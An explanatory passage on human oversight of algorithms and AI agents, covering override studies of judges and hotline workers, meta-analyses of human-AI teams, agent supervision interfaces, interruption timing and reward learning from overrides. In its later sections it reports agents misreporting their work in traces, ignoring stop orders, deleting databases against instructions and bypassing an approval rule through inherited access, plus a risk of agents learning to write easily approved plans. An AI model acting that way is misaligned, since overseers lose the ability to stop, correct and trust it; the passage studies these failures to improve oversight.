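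*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up with a more robust statistical method, again found that workers overrode wrong scores appropriately in most cases. It also found a slight tendency for workers to go along with the tool when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Making overrides harder lowers f, but it can also lower h.

Neither analysis assigned workers to conditions at random. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which some child-protection workers had an algorithm's support when deciding what to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21% with the algorithm. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that it shifted their attention to information that complemented the algorithm's score. The trial compared workers with and without the algorithm, so it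 doesn't directly show that their overrides helped, but a calculation in the paper suggests that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

### Judges who depart from a risk score

The evidence on bail judges in the United States is much less favourable to human judgement. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, a judge received risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Under the law, judges were supposed to release most people before trial while limiting misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again). Judges departed from the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained about 12% of the people the algorithm recommended releasing, and released more than half of those it recommended detaining.

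A judge might depart from the algorithm's recommendation because she weighs the trade-off differently and wants to release fewer people overall, or because she believes the algorithm is wrong about who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues wanted to assess only the beliefs, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they compared misconduct among those defendants with the misconduct there would be if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks people in the same order would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison.

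Some people whom the algorithm would release were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. The court assigns judges more or less at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. The researchers could therefore estimate the missing outcomes by comparing results across judges.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the usual rate. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Random overriding makes h equal to f in the override condition, so if an agent is wrong 5% of the time, a good override would have to gain more than 19 times what a bad one loses.

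The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They overrode it as often as their colleagues did and were no more experienced. Their politics and demographics were similar, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the information that the algorithm had in much the same way.

The better judges differed from the others in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicts each judge's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges outperformed their own models, so the extra information was helping them, while the other judges did worse than theirs. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money when deciding whether to set bail, while the others put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more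 low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. These additional detentions had no detectable effect on misconduct.

The court had about 60 judges, so the successful 10% may be only half a dozen people, and Angelova and colleagues call their evidence about what sets these judges apart suggestive. The finding that most overrides did harm is better supported, since it held for several definitions of misconduct and several ways of estimating the missing outcomes. The setting may partly explain this finding. Judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything, whereas the hotline workers had a caller on the line and the original records to search.

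The law permitted the judges only one aim, which the algorithm shared. In shops and warehouses, people who override a system may be pursuing aims that it leaves out. Fogliato and colleagues describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) on how letting merchants in the automotive industry override a data-driven tool affects profits. Kesavan and Kushwaha concluded that firms should reconsider the value of giving managers this power. Fogliato and colleagues add that the effect can differ from one group of decisions to another. They also cite a study of store managers who improved on an automatic ordering system by accounting for the cost of handling products in the store and the extra sales that a well-stocked shelf can bring.

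### Doctors and unsafe advice

An intensive-care doctor is more like the robot's operator than a judge is, because the doctor must decide quickly and the patient may be deteriorating. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for a series of on-screen patients. The doctors saw either the case alone, the case with other doctors' prescriptions, or the case with an AI system's suggestion, which sometimes came with a simple explanation of which patient data had mattered most. The AI suggestion influenced their doses considerably, but adding the explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were also did not match how much the explanations influenced them.

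In a 2024 study, the same research group put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward and tracked their eye movements while an AI system gave them safe or unsafe recommendations, with four kinds of explanation on display. The doctors looked longer at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But they didn't look noticeably longer at any of the explanations when the advice was unsafe, which is when the explanations were supposed to help most. Eye movements are only an indirect measure of decisions, and the sample was small.

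This fits the hotline case, where workers found errors by going back to the call and the records. A doctor who doubts a dose can check the patient's blood pressure, which is evidence about the patient, whereas the explanation is only evidence about the system.

### People and systems across many experiments

Most laboratory studies measure how well a person does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well the person does with the AI's advice, but don't isolate the effect of overrides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 comparisons in total. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision.

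In the main comparison, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of them did better alone. They did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. These results can both hold because the AI was often better than the person, so its advice helped people, but they also overruled some of its correct answers.

The average covers two opposite results. Combining people with the AI gave a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two when people were better, but a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both.

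| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The proposed reason is that people who know a task well also know when to trust their own judgement, while people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't tell which of the AI's verdicts to reject.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well combinations of people and AI performed. They suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to who does which part of the work. Bansal, Wu and colleagues had already pointed out, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, that earlier studies favouring explanations found improvements only where the AI alone beat both the person and the best team. In that setting, an explanation can raise a team's score just by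 persuading people to stop overriding the AI, which they could do without reading any explanation.

Explanations may also help under some conditions and hurt under others, even though the 106 experiments together gave a null result. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) checked which of the same studies told participants the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition that did. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, so participants had little chance of learning when the AI was wrong.

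| Combination compared with the better of person and AI | Explanations without feedback | Explanations with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in standard deviations | −0.31 | +0.30 |
| 95% interval | −0.48 to −0.11 | −0.18 to +0.48 |
| Number of comparisons | 148 | 24 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can check them against results. The loss without feedback is fairly well established, but the gain with feedback rests on 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. No experiment in the set varied only feedback, so the studies with feedback may differ in other ways too. A hospital could still easily act on this by telling the operator after each trip whether the robot hit anything.

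*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats Vaccaro and colleagues' earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone. That is the easier comparison, and people can improve on it by following a strong AI more closely. Results on both comparisons were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers describe these patterns as exploratory, and people checked the automated pipeline's work on only 30 papers at each stage.

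These averages are a warning to an operator whose system is better than she is at the task they share. They are less informative about aims that the experiments didn't score. For example, a robot that travels very quickly but blocks a stretcher would score well in most of these comparisons.

### A rule for the operator

An operator will rarely know q, h or f, but the evidence supports a rule that doesn't require them. She should override when she can name a fact or value that the agent lacks and that would change its choice, and she should record that fact or value. The hotline workers had such facts in the original records, and the store managers had such values in their handling costs. Most of the judges had neither, and their overrides added noise.

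| The operator's reason | What the robot lacks | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| A team is treating a patient on route A | The fact | Override |
| The robot should make way for a stretcher | The value, since its cost sum has no term for this | Override |
| "It hit a trolley last week, so 0.4 must be too low" | Perhaps nothing, since one collision is weak evidence | Let it go and ask for a tally of collisions |
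| "It's lunchtime" | Depends on whether its forecast already allows for the time of day | Find out, and override at mealtimes if it doesn't |
| "This doesn't look right" | Unknown | Pause the robot if that is cheap, and look |

If the robot's forecast already includes the lunchtime trolleys, an operator who overrides the robot because of them is counting them twice. The explanation can help prevent this mistake by showing which inputs the robot used, provided the explanation has passed the kind of test the engineer ran on the cost table.

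Pausing the robot should require less evidence than changing its route, because an unnecessary pause usually does little harm. If one takes 30 seconds, L is 0.5. With the error rates used above, pausing is worthwhile if a necessary pause saves more than about 1.6, and preventing a single collision saves 5 even at the low weight the robot gives collisions. An operator may therefore be right to stop the robot on a hunch that would not justify sending it down route B. This doesn't hold when the robot is in a narrow corridor with a stretcher behind it, because stopping is then the dangerous choice.

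The operator should note the robot's choice, the action she wanted and her reason before she knows how the trip turned out. If she has to act at once, she can add the reason a minute later. Notes on trips where she disagreed but let the robot continue are just as useful, because they show what happens when nobody intervenes. The judges' results suggest also grouping the notes by operator, since a policy that suits the best tenth of operators would do harm if the others used it. A note whose only reason is "didn't look right" still records which route she wanted, and a few hundred of these would show whether her hunches predict bad trips.

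## Supervising AI agents while they work

An operator who overrides an agent only when she can name what it lacks must first know what it is doing. This is easy with the delivery robot, which picks one route per trip. But a language-model agent may take dozens of steps in a few minutes, and a mistaken step usually looks like the others.

Suppose such an agent dispatches the hospital's robots. It reads messages from the wards, checks stock in the pharmacy's system, assigns robots to deliveries and cancels orders that nobody needs any more. The operator has other work and checks on the agent from time to time.

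### What the operator sees and can do

Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that browse the web, run code and handle files, has most of the controls an operator supervising them could expect.

1. The agent proposes a plan, and the user can edit it before anything happens.
2. While the agent works, one panel shows its browser live and another shows the trace, a running text description of each action. The user can take over the browser at any point.
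3. Before an action that it cannot reverse, such as a payment, the agent has to ask for approval.
4. At the end, the agent gives its answer with a summary of how it got there. The user can fold the trace into short summaries, or click on an action to see a screenshot from that moment.

Users can also run several tasks at once. Agents are slow, and in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026), eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later. By then it is too late to take over, and they can only review the work.

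Editing, taking over and refusing approval all depend on noticing that something is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people do that, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

### How a sensible process hides a wrong answer

In the first study, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks at the same time. One was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Participants could change the plan, step in or start again, but 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

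The most common cause was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. On the aquarium's website, the agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay different prices, and only two participants realised this. On a children's museum's website, it assumed that the family lived in Washington. The aquarium's site makes residents tick a box, while the museum's site shows all its prices on one page, so the agent's assumption seems to have depended on the page layout.

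The trace was sometimes false. One participant ordered a pizza with two extras, read in the trace that all three items were in the cart, and believed it, although the browser showed only two items.

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter displays by hand for the second study. One was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. Another, the citation display, was a short text with links to screenshots. The third, the specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct.

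| Display | Right verdict on wrong answers | Right verdict on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they mostly wrote that the process looked reasonable, and one added that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

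That is a poor reason, because a wrong answer usually comes from the same process as a right one. "Open the aquarium's website, find the prices, multiply by four and compare" describes both a correct run and one in which the agent invented the child's price. Suppose that 70% of an agent's answers are correct, and that the process looks sensible in 95% of the correct runs and 90% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process should then raise a person's confidence in the answer only from 70% to 71%. The flowchart shows little except the process, which may be why it did worst.

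The specification display, which left out the agent's process, didn't work either. People who used it found it hard to connect the list to what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often than people with the other displays.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked the specification to the trace, so that clicking a requirement showed the corresponding text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the standard one. Half the answers were wrong.

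The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which measures a difference between two averages against the ordinary spread of the results:

g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s

M₁ is the average with the new display, M₀ is the average with the old one, and s is the standard deviation pooled across the two. Small samples exaggerate the ratio (M₁ − M₀)/s, so it is multiplied by J, a correction slightly below 1. When people spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new display and 270.8 with the old one, with a standard deviation of about 61.7. The ratio is therefore −41.2/61.7, or about −0.67, and the correction brings it to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

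| | Standard display | New display | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when spotting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time over all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when missing a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The gain in speed is uncertain because its interval includes zero. People gave 37 correct verdicts out of 48 with the new display, compared with 35 with the standard one. The published averages are consistent only if people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct verdicts were on correct answers, which two people had rejected with the standard display. So people caught no more errors with the new display, but they felt surer about the 11 they missed.

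The ticks may be part of the reason. They were based on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. The ticks looked like verified results, although nobody had verified them. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. This may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays, and a busy operator would rarely have time to redo a task.

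The list of assumptions was more useful, and participants in the second study praised it. A reader can compare "Assumes that the family does not live in Washington" with what she knows. For the dispatcher, the equivalent would be "assumes that the patient is still on ward 4". A nurse can check that quickly, and reading about stock levels and routes would not have made her think of it.

### Checks that cannot find the fault

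Checking the result instead of the process avoids this problem, but only if the check can fail when the result is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and had a defect that those tests did not reveal in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

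One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

Participants made 71 usable attempts at tasks with a silent defect. They fixed the defect in 28 and handed in faulty code in 43. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced what participants had done in each case.

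| What happened when the defect survived | Attempts |
|---|---|
| They ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| They ran general checks, such as the supplied example again | 23 |
| They tested a particular risk, but not the one with the defect | 5 |
| They produced output that revealed the defect and misread it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Laziness explains few of the 43 failures. In 37 of them, people did more than they had to, but most of their extra checks were ones that faulty code would pass as easily as sound code. Asking the same agent to "check the code" has this weakness too, if the person doesn't know what it tested.

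After three tasks, the researchers showed people how well their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but they targeted the checks better and read the results better. Their confidence hardly changed. The improvement fits Berger and colleagues' finding that explanations help when people can compare them with outcomes, though practice could explain some of it.

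A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the supplied tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, an operator who has just caught a mistake by the dispatcher would be more careful for only about one more task.

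### Displays that did help

Redesigned explanations worked much better in another experiment. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 students written solutions to school mathematics problems and asked whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. One group read plain text. The others could step through the same solution as highlighted text, as lines of simple code, or as a diagram with arrows connecting each number to the numbers it came from.

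| Format | Correct verdicts | Found the wrong step | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time between individual formats were not significant.

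Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so someone who rejected everything without reading it would have scored 90% on the verdicts, better than any group. A format that merely made students more suspicious would also have raised their verdict scores. The middle column is better evidence, because students couldn't locate the wrong step through suspicion alone. The diagram led plain text by 19 points in that column.

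The result is compatible with those of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues because the tasks are so different. A school problem has four to seven steps, and everything a student needs to find the mistake is on the screen. If a solution multiplies where it should add, a diagram makes that visible. The aquarium calculation was wrong because of a price on a website and a fact about the family, and a clearer picture of the agent's arithmetic would show neither. The mathematics students also saw an error nine times out of ten, while the supervisor of a good agent may not see one all day.

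An interactive diagram would help the operator check how the dispatcher added up three route costs, but she needs the ward's records to find out whether the patient has moved.

### When to interrupt

Early in a run, the operator has little evidence that it is going wrong. Later she has more, but there may be less to save. Let p be the probability that the run is heading for failure, given what she has seen so far. Let r be the chance that stepping in would rescue it, V the loss this would prevent, and c the cost of an interruption. Stepping in pays when

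p × r × V > c

This resembles the condition for overriding, except that p and r change during the run. In general, p moves towards 0 or 1 as evidence comes in, while r falls, dropping sharply when the agent does something irreversible.

Suppose that in one run in ten, the dispatcher cancels an infusion that a patient still needs. The pharmacy throws the infusion away, and making another takes 60 minutes. An interruption takes 5 minutes, and nine in ten interventions work.

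| When the operator steps in | Average gain per run |
|---|---|
| At the start of every run, before there is anything to see | 0.1 × 0.9 × 60 − 5 = 0.4 minutes |
| Just before the cancellation, when she can recognise 80% of the bad runs | 0.1 × 0.8 × (0.9 × 60 − 5) = 3.9 minutes |
| After the cancellation | Nothing, and she loses the 5 minutes |

The best time for a supervisor to check an agent's work is usually just before an irreversible action. This assumes that she is watching at that point, that the agent waits for her, and that the benefit of checking outweighs the time it takes.

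It is hard to establish whether an interruption helped. If the operator corrects the dispatcher and the delivery goes well, it might have gone well anyway. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) solves this by rerunning the episode. It uses a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock, and a program can restore any earlier state exactly.

1. They restore the state just before the step in question.
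2. They replace the agent's action with the supervisor's correction and let the same agent carry on alone, five times.
3. They restore the same state again, repeat the agent's original action, and let it carry on five times from there.
4. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the intervention.

The third step serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial, because the agent sometimes recovers without help. When the researchers restarted failed runs at a random step and changed nothing, 28% of the continuations succeeded.

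In one episode, the shop owed a customer money for late deliveries, and the agent sent him an incomplete email. Most of the models that diagnosed the failure proposed a better email. With that correction, the agent usually succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five without it. One model instead changed the refund in the previous step. The agent never succeeded after that change, but it succeeded in three of five continuations from the same step without it. Only the rerun could show that this correction did harm, lowering the success rate by 60 percentage points.

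ReplayRCA uses language models, rather than people, as supervisors. In one test, a model was given the whole record of a failed run and told that it had failed. In another, it saw a run one step at a time and decided, before each irreversible action, whether to let the agent proceed. It could step in only once. Four models took both tests on the same 62 failing runs.

| Supervising model | Effect when diagnosing afterwards | Effect when supervising live |
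|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

Only the difference for GPT-6.1 Sol is statistically significant. This model tended to step in early, and 81% of its live interventions made the agent read something, such as a policy document, instead of correcting its next action. The agent then carried on and could still make the mistake. In the hospital example, the operator would be telling the dispatcher to reread the ward's messages instead of blocking the cancellation.

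A human supervisor would probably do worse than these scores suggest. Of the 87 runs in the live test, 62 were heading for failure, so it was usually right to suspect a run. Unnecessary interventions did almost no damage in this simulation, apart from a fixed penalty of 5 points. The model also examined every irreversible action afresh while the agent waited, and a run had 17 of these on average. The method also requires an environment that can be returned to an earlier state. An engineer could rerun the dispatcher in a copy of the pharmacy's system, but not on the ward.

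### When the agent does not stop

All of this assumes that an interruption works. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents by what went wrong between the agent and the people around it. It also separates incidents at low autonomy, where a person takes part in each step, from those at high autonomy, where the agent acts on its own between contacts with a person.

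In 42 incidents, somebody recognised the problem and tried but failed to stop the agent or hand over to a human. Twenty-five of these involved agents at low autonomy, which usually carried on or got worse after the user objected. Users of the companion chatbot Replika, for example, reported that it continued its sexual advances after they had rejected them. The other 17 involved agents at high autonomy. In one, a director of alignment at Meta saw an agent deleting her emails in bulk and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It kept going until she reached her computer and ended the program, by which time it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

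In another 60 incidents, the failure was visible but nobody had time to prevent its effect. In 54 of these, the agent was working with high autonomy. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues caution that the counts cover reported incidents and don't measure how often agents fail in use.

Many of these failures happened because users gave prohibitions and orders to stop in the same way as every other instruction, and a language model treats a ban in the prompt as more text to take into account. Replit's coding agent, for example, deleted a founder's live database although he had told it to change nothing. Designers can remove this cause by setting limits outside the model, which are stronger, but those limits have to apply to the agent itself. Amazon required two people to approve changes to live systems, but an agent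 called Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed that rule, and took a service offline for about 13 hours.

So the dispatcher's stop button should cut off its access to the pharmacy's system rather than send it a message. The hospital can also make fewer actions irreversible. If every cancellation took effect only after ten minutes, the operator would have a good chance of rescuing the order during that time. This would keep r in the formula above high for longer, but the pharmacy would waste some preparation.

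### Saving attention for the steps that need it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) raises a more basic objection to relying on an operator at all. It argues that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision needs.

1. An agent produces more text, and faster, than a person can follow, and it keeps asking her to approve things.
2. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, so she gradually stops reading them.
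3. Because the agent now does the work, she also gets less practice at it and becomes worse at recognising mistakes.
4. The better the agent becomes, the rarer and harder the remaining mistakes are, and the less prepared she is when one comes.

The last step is an observation about automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983. The second has some support from the coding experiment, if a single faultless task really did undo the effect of a warning. The third is less certain for agents, because much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from programmers' accounts of their own work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did. With 36 participants, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect, or one that takes years to appear. Skill clearly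 mattered, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to supervising agents, because an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen, whereas a search engine returns results for someone to judge. They agree that better tools would help, but add that no display eliminates the fatigue of a long shift. To manage this fatigue, they recommend breaks, rotation, and regular practice at the task without the agent.

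Several of their remedies are designed around people's limited attention. The agent can do routine work within fixed limits but needs explicit approval for consequential steps, and it presents related actions together for one review.

In ReplayRCA, the failed runs averaged 66 steps, while a run in the live test had about 17 irreversible actions. These figures suggest that asking only about irreversible actions would remove roughly three-quarters of the requests. But an operator with ten such runs a day would still face 170 requests, and could easily start approving them without reading. Grouping related requests helps more. If the dispatcher wants to cancel 12 orders because a ward has closed, the operator only needs to decide once whether the ward has closed, and then check the list for exceptions.

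Checking for irreversible actions also misses some mistakes. In the aquarium calculation, the agent made a wrong assumption about the family, but nothing it did was irreversible, and no approval request would have caught the error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that asking about every assumption would bring back the fatigue, and they leave open where to set the threshold.

It is reasonable for an agent to ask a question only when the answer could change what it does. Suppose the dispatcher doesn't know how heavily the hospital wants to count a collision. With the other weights as they are, route A has the lowest total up to a collision weight of about 8.3. If the plausible values run from 5 to 7, the robot takes A in any case, and the question would waste the nurse's time. If they run from 5 to 10, the choice depends on her answer, and the agent should ask. This test works only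 for uncertainties the agent has noticed. It won't help with a stretcher if the weighted sum has no term for it, so the operator still has to look at some ordinary runs unprompted.

When a person has to approve an agent's action, the request should show what would make that action wrong. "Cancel infusion for bed 12?" makes it easy to say yes without checking. Adding "Assumes that the patient went home this morning; the ward's records still list her" gives the reviewer the fact on which the decision depends. The information about the ward's records should come directly from those records, because an agent that is wrong about the patient may also be wrong about what it checked.

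Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger, which nobody has yet demonstrated in a working system. Developers often train models on people's reactions, and an approval looks the same in the data whether the operator studied the plan or just clicked because they were tired. If training counts both as success, the agent may learn to write plans that are easy to approve without study. A hospital that intends to learn from its operators' decisions should therefore record what they looked at before approving, as well as the approval.

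## Turning overrides into corrected values

When the operator sends the delivery robot down route B instead of route A, she corrects only that trip. The robot still gives a collision a weight of 5 and passing through a patient's room a weight of 0.5, so it will choose route A again tomorrow. To learn from the override, it has to calculate which weights would have made it choose route B.

### What one override implies

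Let k_c be the weight of a collision and k_p the weight of a patient's room, with time fixed at 1 per minute. Route A costs 10 + 0.4k_c + 4k_p, and route B costs 14 + 0.1k_c + k_p. If B is cheaper by the operator's weights, then

0.3k_c + 3k_p > 4

The left side is what B saves on collisions and rooms, and the right side is the four minutes it adds. The learned weights give only 3 on the left, so at least one of them is too low.

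This inequality doesn't stop the weights from rising too far. Setting k_c to 50 would satisfy it, but the robot would then take route C, because C totals 19 and B totals 19.5. If the operator also prefers B to C, then 0.1k_c + k_p must be below 5, which rules out such weights. But her choice of B shows that preference only if she considered C, which she wouldn't have done if she thought it was closed that day.

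Many weights still satisfy both conditions. The table gives the costs under four pairs of weights, starting with the robot's own. Routes D and E belong to a second trip that passes no patients' rooms. D takes 10 minutes with 0.6 expected collisions, and E takes 14 minutes with 0.1.

| Weights (k_c, k_p) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0.5) | 14 | 15 | 19 | 13 | 14.5 |
| (10, 0.5) | 16 | 15.5 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
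| (5, 1) | 16 | 15.5 | 19 | 13 | 14.5 |
| (10, 2) | 22 | 17 | 19 | 16 | 15 |

The pairs (10, 0.5) and (5, 1) give identical costs for A, B and C, so a robot with either would take B. On the second trip, a robot with (10, 0.5) takes E and one with (5, 1) takes D. More overrides of route A can't settle which pair is right, because they don't show whether the operator minds the collisions or the patients' rooms. Routes A and B both have a tenth of a collision for every patient's room, and C has neither, so the two objectives always rise and fall together.

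The calculation also assumes that she accepts the robot's forecasts. If she shares the robot's weights and overrides it only because the lunchtime trolleys make her doubt its forecast of 0.4 collisions, a learner that uses that forecast will raise a weight that was already correct. The hospital should therefore check the forecast against the accident log before it lets an override change any weights.

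### Asking for a reason

The operator's stated reason can show whether to change k_p or k_c, which her choice alone does not. If she says "too many patients' rooms", the learner can keep k_c at 5, and k_p must then lie between about 0.83 and 4.5. If she says "it might hit somebody", the learner can keep k_p at 0.5, and k_c must then lie between about 8.3 and 45.

An incomplete reason can mislead the learner, though. Suppose an operator's own weights are (10, 2), but she mentions only the rooms. The learner leaves the collision weight unchanged, settles on (5, 1), and sends the robot down D on the second trip, although she wanted E. Her reason was true, but the learner treated her silence about collisions as approval of their weight.

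Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, address this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass at varying distances from a laptop. The robot can't tell whether the laptop is unimportant to her or whether she was too busy to attend to it. Their model gives each objective its own attention factor βᵢ:

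P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the amount of objective i in the demonstration and θᵢ is its weight in the reward. If βᵢ is close to zero, any value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. The method looks for objectives whose amounts vary unusually widely between demonstrations, names them in a sentence ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop"), and asks for new demonstrations.

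Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. After demonstrations that followed such a sentence, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale. It got slightly worse when people gave demonstrations without guidance (−0.018) or after watching the robot's current behaviour (−0.016). The gain is small, and the test was favourable, because the robot always named the right objective and everyone had heard the full list of objectives beforehand. In the explanation condition, the learner could also give extra weight to the named objective, because the explanation had directed people's attention to it. The delivery robot should therefore follow "too many rooms" with "and how should I treat collisions?"

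A language model can help interpret a vague remark. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses one to mark which parts of the situation matter, based on an instruction and a demonstration, and then trains the reward to ignore the rest. This reduces the number of explanations to consider, but if the operator mentions only rooms and the model marks only rooms, the learner will ignore collisions.

Another approach avoids the ambiguity by having the person correct the robot's surroundings instead of its motion. Dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture, so any of these changes could be the reason for the correction. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay the robot's motion unchanged and let the person move the objects until the motion is acceptable. Only the moved object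 can then explain the edit. In one test, a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid stood beside the laptop. No model trained on corrections of the arm identified the laptop as the reason, but one model trained on edits of the scene came close to the true preference. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it is unknown whether ordinary users' corrections would be as clear.

The hospital can get a similar benefit by choosing its questions well. For example, asking the operator about D and E separates collisions from rooms because that trip has no rooms. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) extends this idea by selecting feedback from several environments to expose different constraints on the weights. An engineer who tunes weights by hand could also use several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*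 (2018) has the designer set weights separately for each environment, then treats each set as evidence about one true reward.

### Allowing for mistakes

An inequality treats every override as certain, so one slip by the operator could rule out the right weights for good. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a more forgiving method that covers many kinds of feedback. It models the person as someone who usually, but not always, picks the better option. With costs in place of rewards, the chance that she picks route j is

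P(j | k) = exp(−βCⱼ) / Σ exp(−βCₘ)

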